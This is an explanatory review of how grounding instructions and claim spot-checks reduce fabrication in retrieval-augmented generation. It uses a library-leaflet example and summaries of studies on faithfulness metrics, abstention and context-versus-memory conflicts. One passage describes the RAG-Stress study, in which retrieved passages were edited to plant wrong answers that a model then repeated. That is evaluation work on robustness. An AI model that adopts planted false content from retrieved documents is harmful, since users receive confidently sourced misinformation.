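# Grounding Instructions and Claim Spot-Checks Against Fabrication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation

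## Retrieved context, claims and fabrication

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses a language model and a collection of documents to answer questions. A program searches the collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model then writes its answer. Organisations use RAG for work such as customer support and internal search, where answers should come from their own records rather than the model's training data.

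The model can still state things that the passages do not contain or that contradict them. One common measure against this is a grounding instruction, the part of the prompt that tells the model to rely only on the supplied passages. Another is a spot-check, in which a person or a program compares a sample of the model's statements with their sources. To evaluate how well either measure works, researchers have to define the error and decide how to count it, and published studies differ on both.

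### From question to answer

When a user asks a RAG system a question, a retriever, which is a search program, picks passages from the collection. The system puts these passages (the context) into a prompt with the question and any instructions. The language model then generates an answer from that prompt.

The last step does not confine the model to the context. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on both the prompt and the numerical weights learned in training. Those weights carry the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can state with no documents supplied. The model needs this knowledge even to process the English in the passages. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) separates evidence-backed generation, which rests on supplied material, from prior-only generation, which rests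 on training alone. The paper treats both as necessary and says the failure occurs when a system emits prior-only text as though it had evidence behind it.

Models produce unsupported or conflicting claims even when the relevant evidence is in the prompt, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *RT4CHART*. Training may be part of the reason. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) argues that training signals attached only to answers don't specify what a model should do when the context supports no answer, so training never penalises the model for answering anyway. This explains why models answer when the passage is missing better than it explains why they add extra details to a good passage. Models do have outside knowledge they could add. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), models that received no facts,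 under a prompt permitting outside knowledge, still reached 0.299 on F1, a 0-to-1 measure of match with the correct answer.

Many systems are designed to allow this looseness. *Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* (2026) uses the term "best-effort grounding" for systems in which the retrieved evidence informs the answer but individual claims need no explicit support. A correct answer from such a system does not show whether the model used the documents. Parcalabescu, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, makes the same point about benchmark scores for RAG in general.

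### Faithfulness and truth

Suppose a town library has an accurate leaflet with three rules: loans last 21 days, a borrower may renew once, and fines are 20 cents a day. Someone asks the library's RAG system how borrowing works. The retriever finds the leaflet, and the model answers, "You can keep a book for 21 days and renew it twice. Fines stop at 10 dollars. The library is closed on Sundays." The library does close on Sundays, but it has no cap on fines.

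The answer contains four claims, a claim being one statement that a checker can test by itself.

| Claim | Compared with the leaflet | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Loans last 21 days | Supported | True |
| Two renewals | Contradicted (one renewal) | False |
| Fines stop at 10 dollars | Unsupported (no mention of a cap) | False |
| Closed on Sundays | Unsupported (no opening hours) | True |

Faithfulness is the degree to which the context supports an answer's claims. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives the usual formula, the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. The library answer scores 1/4, or 25%. Half of its claims are true, but the context does not support the true claim about Sunday. In Commey's example, a retrieved passage lists side effects of aspirin. The answer repeats three of them correctly and adds that aspirin helps prevent heart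 attacks in some patients. The addition is correct, but the passage does not support it, so faithfulness is 75%.

A fabricated claim is one that an answer presents as coming from the context although the context does not support it. Three of the four library claims are fabricated, including the true one. The Sunday claim would not have been a fabrication if the answer had marked it as coming from outside the leaflet, for instance by adding that the leaflet gives no opening hours.

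A true statement counts as an error if the leaflet doesn't support it, because a reader who has only the leaflet cannot tell the Sunday claim from the 10-dollar cap. Both sound like library rules, and neither appears in the leaflet. Commey adds that a model that answers from parametric knowledge will sometimes be wrong, and that the user then has no source to check. Yu and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. Such details differ between plans and change over time, so the answer has to come from the current product documentation rather than the model's training data.

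Annotators who build test sets for RAG apply this rule even when they are unsure whether a claim is true. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) reproduces a case in which a model added that sesame milk can be made by grinding the seeds to powder and mixing them with liquid. The annotator wrote "This might be correct" but still labelled the added text a hallucination, the field's general word for such errors, because the retrieved passages did not directly state the method.

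Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two standards as formulas. Let $R$ be the reference text and $c$ a claim in the answer, and let $R \models c$ mean that $R$ gives sufficient evidence for $c$. Then an answer counts as a hallucination

- under the faithfulness standard, if for some claim $R \not\models c$;
- under the factual-correctness standard, if for some claim $R \models \neg c$, or if some claim is specific and untrue.

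The full library answer fails both standards. If the model had written only that loans last 21 days and that the library closes on Sundays, the answer would fail the faithfulness standard but pass the other.

Measured hallucination rates can vary widely depending on whether the judge is prompted to check faithfulness or factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues took 900 model answers to general-knowledge questions, and a human annotator judged 499 of them factually correct. GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of those 499 as hallucinations when given a faithfulness-style prompt, and 76 when the prompt described factual correctness. The gap was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.7 (84 against 54), so the effect depends heavily on how the judge model applies the same wording. The references were short answers, which leave almost any elaboration unsupported. Retrieved passages contain more information, so the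 gap is probably narrower in a RAG system.

### Contradictions, additions and bad documents

The two-renewal claim and the 10-dollar cap are both false, but the leaflet contradicts the first and doesn't mention the second. A checker can refute two renewals by citing a line of text, but has to read the whole context to establish that nothing in it bears on the cap. Yu and colleagues' system makes this distinction by labeling each claim as entailed, contradicted or baseless. It returns the conflicting sentences for a contradicted claim and an empty set for a baseless one. Contradicted and baseless claims both count as violations of faithfulness.

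Other researchers divide errors into finer categories. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to mark errors in summaries by ten models. The annotators used "unwanted" for contradictions and for additions that were neither supported nor factual, "benign" for additions supported by world knowledge or sound reasoning, and "questionable" for cases on which people may differ. The Sunday claim would be benign. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an unwanted hallucination in 49% of its summaries, ranking fourth of the ten models. When questionable and benign cases were included, the rate was 84% and it tied for seventh. These rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. Researchers still use different terms for these errors. *FaithBench* uses "intrinsic" for contradictions of the source and "extrinsic" for additions, while other authors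 divide errors into failures of factuality and of faithfulness. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the overlap between such schemes as a sign that researchers are still working out the categories.

Suppose the leaflet is three years old and the library has since cut its loans to 14 days. The claim that loans last 21 days is now false, but it is still faithful to the leaflet. The error is in the document, so neither a grounding instruction nor a comparison with the leaflet would catch it. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) lists several ways retrieval can go wrong: documents can be stale, irrelevant, incomplete, adversarial or badly ranked. When the source is bad, a claim that contradicts it can even be true. In an example from Bao and colleagues, the passage states that water has a smell, so a summary that describes water as odourless is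 a hallucination even though it is correct.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, took passages that supported the right answer to a question and edited one assertion in each so that it supported a particular wrong answer. In one case, the model correctly answered "Tomb Raider" with no documents. Given the edited passage and a prompt that put documents first, it gave the planted answer, "Uncharted", which a faithfulness check would pass.

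### Counting claims and counting answers

A fabrication rate can be a share of claims or a share of answers, and the two can lie far apart. If each claim has probability $p$ of being fabricated, and the $n$ claims in an answer are independent of each other, the probability that the answer contains at least one fabrication is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

When $p$ is 5%, an answer with four claims has a 19% chance of containing a fabrication, and an answer with 20 claims has a chance of $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Most of a system's long answers can therefore contain a fabrication even when 95% of its claims have support.

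Independence is a strong assumption. The share of answers containing a fabrication depends on how fabrications cluster as well as on the rate per claim. At 20 claims per answer, a 5% rate means one fabricated claim per answer on average. This could mean that every answer contains exactly one, or that 5% of answers are entirely fabricated and the rest contain none.

Real figures show both patterns, though they concern factual errors and not faithfulness. PPC Land's *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds* reports a 2026 audit by the research firm Empirank, which examined 1,257 claims about 182 businesses that an OpenAI model with web search had recommended. The evidence contradicted 24 claims, or 1.9%, and 20 of the businesses, or 11.0%, had at least one such claim. With about seven claims per business, independence would predict 12 or 13%, so the errors were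 spread fairly evenly. (The auditors could not resolve another 479 claims, and the true rates could be a good deal higher.)

In a chart OpenAI published for GPT-5, 12.7% of the older o3 model's claims are incorrect, 22.0% of its responses contain at least one major incorrect claim, and its responses average 7.7 correct claims. This implies roughly nine claims per response, so if errors were independent, about 70% of responses would contain at least one. The reported 22% is much lower partly because it covers only major errors. Errors may also cluster in certain responses, but the chart doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

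Longer answers can also offset an improvement in the model. According to the newsletter writer karozieminski, OpenAI's own figures showed that individual claims by GPT-5.5 were about 23% more likely to be correct than those by GPT-5.4, but its answers were only 3% less likely to contain a mistake. The newer model put more facts into each answer.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Studies use "hallucination rate" for different quantities. Some count unsupported claims, and others count answers with at least one unsupported claim. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses a grading model with web access to look for factual errors, so its rates measure factual accuracy rather than agreement with a supplied document.

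Hintsanen uses a different measure, counting cases where the model answered when it should have abstained because the context did not contain the answer. In one test, three models received 100 questions with an empty context, and any answer counted as a hallucination. Without an instruction to abstain, all three had a hallucination rate of 100%, which includes any true answers they gave.

Abstention complicates the denominator too. The test set *AA-Omniscience* (2025) divides wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) does much the same, while *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions, with a warning that its rate does not cover every type of hallucination. The effect is easy to see in figures from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which gives results for two models on a set of short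 factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. For o4-mini the figures were 1%, 24% and 75%. Three different error rates follow from the same results:

| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |
| Questions answered | 54% | 76% |

Readers easily mistake a hallucination rate for the share of all answers that are wrong. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86% by the *AA-Omniscience* method, and karozieminski had to correct this misreading. The model got 57% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to about 37%, which is 86% of the 43% it did not get right.

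Zhou and colleagues avoid the phrase and report a "misleading rate" instead. They take the questions a model answers correctly with no documents and calculate the share on which it switches to the planted wrong answer. The rate was about 20% for GPT-5.6 on a set of trivia questions when the prompt put documents first. None of those switches is a fabrication, because the edited passage supported each wrong answer.

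## What a grounding instruction says and how a model acts on it

A grounding instruction can be one sentence or a long paragraph. The wordings that AI companies publish for developers draw on four clauses, though few prompts contain all four: a restriction to using only the context, a rule for when the context conflicts with the model's memory, permission or a requirement to abstain, and a requirement to give evidence.

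### The clauses

The core of a grounding instruction is to restrict the model to the supplied text. *Provide supporting text*, from AWS's documentation for the Amazon Nova models, recommends the line "DO NOT USE INFORMATION THAT IS NOT IN REFERENCE TEXTS!" Google's *Prompt design strategies* uses a milder version, "Respond with only the text provided." In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a router whose yellow light is blinking slowly. With no documents, the model gives generic advice that starts with restarting the router and modem. When the prompt includes the troubleshooting guide and the restriction, the model repeats the relevant entry word for word. Google added the guide and the restriction together, so the example doesn't show how much the restriction contributed.

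A conflict rule applies when a passage contradicts what the model learned in training. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* acknowledges that the model may revert to its training data if the context states, for example, that crabs are fictional. The guide recommends declaring the context the "only source of truth" for the session. Its sample prompt also tells the model to treat any detail missing from the context as "completely untruthful".

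That phrase equates unsupported claims with false ones. Suppose the library closes on Sundays but the leaflet doesn't mention it. If someone asks whether it does, a model that takes the phrase literally could wrongly answer no. The sample prompt's final instruction, to report missing information as unavailable, may prevent this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises that a lack of evidence should not automatically become a "no".

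A grounding instruction can permit or require abstention. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends giving its model Claude explicit permission to say "I don't know", and claims, without giving figures, that this can drastically reduce false information. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* requires the model to reply "I don't have the information needed to answer that" if it doesn't know the answer from the context, even when the user insists. Using a fixed sentence makes abstentions easy to count. With either instruction, the model must judge whether the context is sufficient.

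Some grounding instructions require the model to show evidence for its answer. Anthropic, for example, suggests having the model look for a supporting quotation for each claim in its draft and remove any claim without one. OpenAI's *Citation formatting* advises developers to specify what the model should do when it finds no support.

A strict instruction must also specify how far the model may reason from the context. Google Cloud warns that a blanket "do not infer" can make the model fail at basic logic or arithmetic, and recommends allowing calculations and deductions from the text while excluding outside information. Yet the sample grounding prompt in the same guide forbids the model to infer anything from the facts provided. If the leaflet gives a fine of 20 cents a day, a borrower whose book is five days late owes one dollar. Asked for that amount, a model following the sample prompt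 literally could only quote the daily rate or report that the answer is unavailable.

OpenAI and Google give different advice on where to put the instruction. For long prompts, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 performed best with instructions before and after the context, and that a single copy works better before the context than after it. Google Cloud recommends putting prohibitions at the end, because Gemini 3 may drop them from a complex request if they come too early. A developer who switches models may therefore have to move the instruction.

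OpenAI's recent guidance relies less on absolute commands. For GPT-5.5, it advises developers to reserve words such as "only" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions, and to define what needs support and how much evidence is enough. A ban on outside facts could still be such a rule in a system that answers from company policy. The sample prompts in *Using GPT-6.2* cover writing style, task completion, coding and design, and none contains a grounding clause. One encourages the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them, which conflicts with a strict grounding instruction whenever the documents lack a detail.

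### Three versions for the library

The library could use any of these instructions with its leaflet:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Permissive | Use the leaflet below to answer. You may add general knowledge about libraries if you are confident of it. |
| Middling | Answer from the leaflet below. If you add anything from outside it, label the addition. You may say that you don't know. |
| Strict | Answer only from the leaflet below, even if it conflicts with what you know. You may calculate from its rules. If it does not answer part of the question, write "The leaflet does not say" for that part. |

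If someone asks whether the library opens on Sundays, the permissive version allows the model to answer "The library is closed on Sundays", although the reader will probably assume this came from the leaflet. This version follows OpenAI's permissive wording for GPT-4.1, which lets the model use some of its own knowledge if it is confident in the answer. Confidence is a poor safeguard here because a model can be confident about libraries in general and wrong about this one.

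The middle version allows "The leaflet gives no opening hours, but many libraries close on Sundays." The addition is not a fabrication because the answer makes clear that it doesn't come from the leaflet. The strict version allows only "The leaflet does not say." It applies this rule to each part of a question separately, so someone who asks about both loan periods and Sundays still learns that loans last 21 days.

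Labels help only when they are accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* recommends phrases such as "Based on the provided context" when the model is unsure. If the model puts that phrase before the Sunday claim, it attributes the claim to a leaflet that doesn't contain it.

### How the words affect the output

A model generates text in two stages. It first calculates a probability for each possible next word. In Google's example, the probabilities after "The dog jumped over the" include 0.77 for "fence", 0.12 for "ledge" and 0.03 for "blanket". A decoding procedure then chooses either the most probable word or one drawn at random according to the probabilities.

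A grounding instruction adds text to the input from which the model calculates these probabilities. Suppose the library model has written "You can renew it". The instruction might raise the probability of "once" from 0.80 to 0.97 and lower that of "twice" from 0.15 to 0.02 (these figures are invented). This makes the model more likely to copy from the leaflet and less likely to recall something from training, but it could still write "twice". Always choosing the most probable word would prevent this error, but not errors where the unsupported word is the most probable one.

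The instruction leaves the model's parametric knowledge in place, and no program compares the answer with the leaflet before the user sees it, so unsupported claims can get through. *Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs*, the survey that defines best-effort grounding, also describes two stricter levels. Soft grounding discourages unsupported output through rewards, critique or revision, but such output can still appear. Hard grounding requires the system to support, cite, revise or withhold each claim. A strict prompt contains the same requirement as hard grounding but can't enforce it. All 13 of the survey's core search systems use best-effort or soft grounding.

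### An early test of wording

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, tested how far a prompt's wording could get a model to rely on a supplied passage instead of its memory. Their main model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. They chose questions that the model could answer correctly from memory, then replaced the correct answer in each passage with a random name of the same type. For example, one passage about the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show named the headliner as Bosco instead of Lady Gaga.

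Let $p_o$ be the share of responses that contain the original answer and $p_s$ the share that contain the substitute. The memorisation ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

and a model that always followed the passage would score 0.

The base prompt contained just the passage and the question. One variant added "based on the given text" to the question, and another put an instruction in front. A third variant presented the passage as a statement by a narrator called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The researchers also tried the opinion framing and the instruction together. All figures are percentages:

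| Prompt | Substitute answer ($p_s$) | Original answer ($p_o$) | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.0 | 32.1 | 35.2 |
| "Based on the given text" | 71.9 | 14.4 | 16.6 |
| Instruction | 74.2 | 16.0 | 17.7 |
| Bob's opinion | 79.4 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| Opinion and instruction | 79.1 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Base, with counterfactual examples | 86.9 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Opinion and instruction, with counterfactual examples | 90.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

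The opinion framing and the instruction together cut the ratio from 35.2% to 9.1%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the framing works because a memorised fact is not enough to answer a question about someone's opinion. The model may have learned who headlined the show, but it can find out what Bob thinks only from the passage. The framing changes the question itself rather than restricting how the model may answer it.

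The lowest ratio, 3.0%, also required counterfactual examples in the prompt, up to 16 of them, each pairing an altered passage with an answer that followed it. Even with the base prompt, these examples reduced the ratio to 7.0%, lower than any change in wording achieved alone. Examples with unaltered passages raised it to 53.3%. Those passages agree with common knowledge, so the model could have produced the same answers from memory.

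The ratio excludes responses that contain neither name. These made up at least 8.9% of responses under the base prompt and at least 13.0% under the opinion framing with the instruction, so some of the lost memorised answers were not replaced by faithful ones. The edited passages could also contain clues to the original answer. For example, the passage about Bosco still mentions *Joanne*, a Lady Gaga album.

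In the same study, Zhou and colleagues tested abstention with 113 multiple-choice questions about recent news. For 50 of them, the retrieved documents did not contain the answer, so the correct choice was "I don't know". GPT-3.5 got 30.6% of these right with the base prompt and 87.8% with the opinion framing and instruction, and it still answered every answerable question correctly. The much smaller Llama-2-7B-chat improved only from 14.3% to 36.7%.

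These instructions were far weaker than the ones developers now publish. A program used a language model to write candidate instructions and kept the one that performed best. One of the resulting instructions reads "read the given information and answer the corresponding question". It doesn't restrict the model to that information and has no rule for handling conflicts or abstaining, so the study doesn't show how well a modern strict instruction would have worked.

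The opinion framing also has mixed effects on newer models. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) tested it, together with an instruction, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On simple questions with altered passages, the share of answers that exactly matched the expected text rose from 49.0% to 67.4% for Llama and from 64.2% to 69.2% for Qwen. On FaithEval, a test set in which the conflicts lie in chains of reasoning, the share fell from 53.1% to 15.1% for Llama and from 23.8% to 13.9% for Qwen.

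### Context and memory inside the model

Some researchers have examined not only a model's inputs and outputs but also its activations, the numbers each layer calculates as it processes text. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* compares activations for paired statements, one agreeing with the model's parametric knowledge and one contradicting it. The activations form two clusters that the paper describes as linearly separable, meaning a flat boundary can divide them. The difference tends to be larger in deeper layers, and irrelevant text in the context makes it less distinct.

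The researchers used this finding to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether a statement conflicts with the model's knowledge. They trained it on edited facts and report that it also worked on RAG data. The probe is better evidence than the paper's scatter plots, which use a projection that distorts distances.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the conflict. It doesn't show that the model uses this information to choose an answer, since the information could have no effect on later layers. It also doesn't show that a grounding instruction changes anything.

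In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) tested cause and effect by altering the activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a false context, such as "The capital of France is London", with a question and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. They fine-tuned the model on 2,048 examples and then measured pair accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers "Paris" when told to ignore the context and "London" when told to use only the context. A model that always copies the context, or always recalls what it learned in training, scores zero.

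The researchers ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the instruction, then copied some activations from one run into the other to find where the instruction takes effect. Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The answer from the context became probable only after layer 24, which suggests that the model selects a source before it retrieves the answer.

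They then looked for a single direction in the activations that controls the selection. Let $h$ be the list of activations after layer 16 and $u$ a vector of length 1 pointing in that direction. With the instruction deleted from the prompt, they replaced $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h - (u^\top h)\,u + c\,u.$$

The subtraction removes the component of $h$ in the direction $u$, and the last term adds a chosen amount back. Setting $c$ to 6 steers the model towards the context, and −6 steers it towards memory.

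This gave a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for the same model with a written instruction. The direction also worked in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without the fine-tuning, where it reached 73%, well above that version's accuracy with the written instruction. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B. Across versions of Llama, pair accuracy correlated strongly (0.908) with how far apart the two instructions placed the activations along $u$.

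These results are good evidence that an instruction can change which source a model draws on, as well as how its answer sounds. The 73% figure also suggests that the ordinary model could switch sources more reliably than it did with the written instruction. Even so, the fine-tuned model failed on 5% of the pairs when given its instruction, though it had been trained on the task.

The findings are harder to apply to RAG. The context in these experiments always supplied an answer, so they did not test abstention. The method also worked better when the model could copy an answer than when it had to reason from the context. When a model invents a cap on library fines, the context has no competing answer for it to copy. A long answer may also take most of its sentences from the context and one from memory, and a test with short answers can't show how a single direction would affect such an answer.

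### Training on examples with context

Fine-tuning taught Minder and colleagues' model to follow the instruction more reliably because the instruction determined the correct answer in each example. Instruction tuning, a more ordinary kind of training, can also make a model rely on its context. The model learns from pairs of instructions and suitable responses, some of which come with a supporting document. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared models trained with and without such documents, using a dataset of 29,000 examples.

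Training with context minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(i,c,r)} \sum_{t_k \in r} \log P_\theta(t_k \mid i, c, t_{<k}),$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $i$ the instruction, $c$ the context, $r$ the response and $t_k$ its $k$-th token. The loss is smaller when the model gives the tokens of the correct response a higher probability. If the context contains the necessary facts, the model can achieve this by copying them. Without $c$, it has to get the facts from its weights. Training with context therefore favours using the supplied text, even if no example contains a grounding instruction.

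Training with context raised average scores on 11 datasets by 3.8 to 6.3 percentage points, depending on the model, when documents were supplied at test time. The gains were larger on a set of questions whose passages contradicted common knowledge, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 75.1% for Llama 2 7B, from 60.7% to 72.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 58.2% to 71.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. A few scores fell, including Qwen's on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents.

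Lee and colleagues also measured which part of the input received the most attention as the model generated each token. In the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with context, the context received the most attention for 60.6% of tokens, compared with 23.6% in the version trained without it. The version trained without context more often attended to the text it had already written. Its activations with and without a document were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.55 for the version trained with context.

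The models trained with context did worse when they had to answer from memory, without documents. Training on about equal numbers of examples with and without context gave the most balanced single model. Using two models, one for questions that came with context and one for questions that didn't, worked better still.

These experiments did not vary the grounding instruction, so they show that training can make a model readier to use a document, but not that the model will then obey a ban on outside knowledge. Obeying the ban does at least involve using evidence from documents, which the model has already learned to do. The models had little practice in abstaining when there was no evidence, because Lee and colleagues trained them on passages chosen for their relevance to the response.

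## How much a stricter instruction reduces fabrication

When the context does not contain the answer, a stricter instruction makes models answer less often. In controlled tests, it has prevented between about a third and nearly all of these answers. We have much less evidence about the more common case, in which the retriever has found a good passage but the model may add an unsupported detail. The main attempt to compare strict and permissive prompts in that case failed because the two prompts also produced answers in different formats.

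### Questions the context cannot answer

Hintsanen wrote 50 questions, ten for each of five conditions. In one condition, the context contained the answer. In the others, the answer was missing, two sources contradicted each other, the passages were on the right topic but lacked the answer, or the prompt demanded a confident answer to an unanswerable question. A model was correct if it answered the ten questions in the first condition and abstained on the other 40.

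Three older OpenAI models went through the questions with no instruction to abstain, and again with a system prompt telling them to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Hintsanen also tested a gate, a program outside the model that blocks answers with weak support. The table gives the hallucination rate as a share of all 50 questions, with the number of errors in brackets:

| Model | No instruction | Instruction | Gate | Instruction and gate |
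|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% (19) | 0% (0) | 20% (10) | 0% (0) |
| GPT-4o | 30% (15) | 0% (0) | 18% (9) | 0% (0) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% (25) | 6% (3) | 24% (12) | 4% (2) |

The rates look too low because the models were supposed to answer ten of the 50 questions. Without the instruction, the models wrongly answered between 37.5% and 62.5% of the other 40. Of GPT-3.5-turbo's three remaining errors, two were answers to questions it should not have answered, and one was an incorrect answer to an answerable question.

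More than half of GPT-4o-mini's errors without the instruction came from the ten questions with conflicting sources, on which it never abstained. The test counted abstaining as the correct response to these questions, which is debatable because many users would prefer an answer that reports both sources. The prompt without the instruction also didn't include this rule, so part of the improvement comes from telling the model what the test counted as correct.

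The zeros prove less than they seem to. If a model's true rate of wrongful answers were 7%, it would still get through 40 such questions without an error about one time in 20. The usual 95% upper limit after no errors in $n$ questions is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is 7% for 40 questions and 6% for 50. For the ten questions in a single condition it is 26%. These limits also assume that the questions are a random sample of what users ask, whereas Hintsanen wrote them by hand and tried only one wording of the instruction. The drop from 19 errors to none is still far too large to be chance.

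In Hintsanen's test of 100 questions with an empty context, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time when they had the instruction, and GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62. The hallucination rate of 100% without the instruction is hard to interpret, because Hintsanen counted an output as an abstention only if it began with the word "abstain". A model not told to use this word could have replied "I don't know" to every question and still been counted as hallucinating every time.

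### Instruction against gate

The gate gives each answer a support deficit,

$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3},$$

and blocks it if $S$ is above 0.55. $A$ is the share of three sampled answers that agree, $P$ is the overlap between the model's answers to the original question and to a reworded one, and $C$ is the share of the answer's content words that can be traced to the context.

The gate alone was much less effective than the instruction, though it never blocked an answerable question. With conflicting sources, it let through 70% of the answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A model that keeps choosing the same source gives consistent answers that reuse many words from the context, so it scores well on all three measures.

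The gate was more useful for GPT-3.5-turbo, which followed the instruction less reliably. With an empty context, the gate blocked all 100 of that model's answers. This was a fairly easy case, because $C$ is 0 without context and an answer can pass only if $A$ and $P$ add up to at least 1.35. Together, the gate and the instruction take about 22 model calls per question, and on the 50 questions they prevented one more error than the instruction alone.

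Given an empty context, GPT-4o-mini answered two questions with both the instruction and the gate, and none with the instruction alone. The gate can only block answers, so this difference must come from random variation between runs. Another run with the instruction alone might also have produced an error or two.

### A test on government policy

In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) found a much smaller effect with more realistic documents. They collected 331 question-and-answer pairs about immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving rules in Singapore. For each question, they removed its pair and gave GPT-4o some or all of the others. They had already filtered out pairs that were too similar, so the remaining ones should not have contained the answer, and the model should have abstained every time.

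The basic prompt asked the model to cite a numbered fact, or to say "no citation" if it found no relevant one. The conservative prompt told it to rely strictly on the context, avoid external knowledge and say "I don't know" if the context had no clear answer. The researchers also tried the opinion framing from Zhou and colleagues' 2023 study, which presents the context as someone's beliefs. The table shows how often the model abstained:

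| Context supplied | Basic | Conservative | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the other pairs | 26.6% | 49.2% | 32.0% |
| Five pairs most similar to the question | 40.2% | 60.7% | 38.4% |
| Five pairs most similar to invented answers | 39.0% | 60.1% | 39.3% |

The conservative prompt removed about a third of the wrongful answers in each row. With the five most similar pairs, GPT-4o answered 198 questions under the basic prompt and 130 under the conservative one. Most of these answers were also false. In Foo and colleagues' grading, mostly incorrect answers fell from 139 to 87, and answers that were at least partly correct fell from 59 to 43.

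Foo and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but a gap of 20 percentage points on 331 questions is much larger than chance would produce. The effect varied by subject. For driving rules, abstention rose from 58.2% to 83.6% with the five most similar pairs. For health insurance, it fell from 72.4% to 69.0%, but that is a difference of only one question out of 29.

The opinion framing did little better than the basic prompt, and slightly worse with the five most similar pairs. In the 2023 study it had worked well on passages with altered facts, where the model could copy a competing answer, but here there was none to copy.

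The comparison is between a weak instruction and a stronger one, because even the basic prompt said what to do when no fact was relevant. The conservative prompt also added the restriction, the ban on outside knowledge, the wording for abstention and permission to combine related facts all at once, so the results can't show which of these made the difference.

Sample size alone does not explain why Hintsanen's results were so much better. In the closest comparable condition, where passages were on topic but lacked the answer, GPT-4o made no errors on Hintsanen's ten questions. If its true error rate had been 39%, the rate with the conservative prompt and the five most similar pairs, the chance of ten correct abstentions would have been below 1%. Either Hintsanen's instruction was more effective or the questions were easier. With the similar pairs, GPT-4o may have mistaken a similar rule for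 the answer, because facts about the same government scheme closely resemble each other.

### Obedience with no facts

A strict prompt had its largest effect in a test that gave the models no facts. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* tested six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 125 questions about entities in Wikidata, a public database. The context was normally a list of about 50 facts, such as "Sungkyunkwan University country South Korea". The strict prompt told the model to answer using only the provided facts and to list those it used.

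One condition replaced the list with the line "No facts are available". F1 was 0.035 with the strict prompt, compared with 0.299 when the models were told to answer to the best of their knowledge. A reworded strict prompt gave 0.019, so the effect did not depend on the exact wording.

The fall in F1 from 0.299 to 0.035 is good evidence that the models obeyed the strict prompt, since they knew some of the answers and mostly withheld them. It is weak evidence that the prompt would help in a working system, where the context is seldom empty. F1 also measures only the match with the correct answer, so a model would score 0 whether it abstained on all 125 questions or answered them all wrongly. The fall therefore shows a loss of correct answers, but not how many fabrications the prompt prevented.

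The study also gave each question the facts that belonged to a different question. F1 was 0.005 with the strict prompt and 0.231 with a permissive prompt, which told the model to combine the facts with its own knowledge. Nearly all of the 0.231 came from questions that the models could already answer unaided. The strict prompt therefore stopped the models from using their memory even when the prompt contained facts. However, those facts were about unrelated subjects. A real retriever's mistakes are usually closer to the question, and a model is more likely to use them.

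### Prompts that differ in more than the instruction

In the same study, a flawed comparison of prompts led to a finding that the author later retracted. The study compared models that had the facts and the strict prompt with models that had neither. On questions that required three or four linked facts, the models seemed to do better without any facts, which the author initially took as a sign that lists of facts interfere with reasoning.

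The problem was that the model without facts could answer from memory, while the model with facts had orders not to. Giving both the strict prompt reversed the result. The figures are F1 scores:

| Condition | Three linked facts | Four linked facts |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, strict prompt | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| No facts, no restriction | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| No facts, strict prompt | 0.04 | 0.06 |

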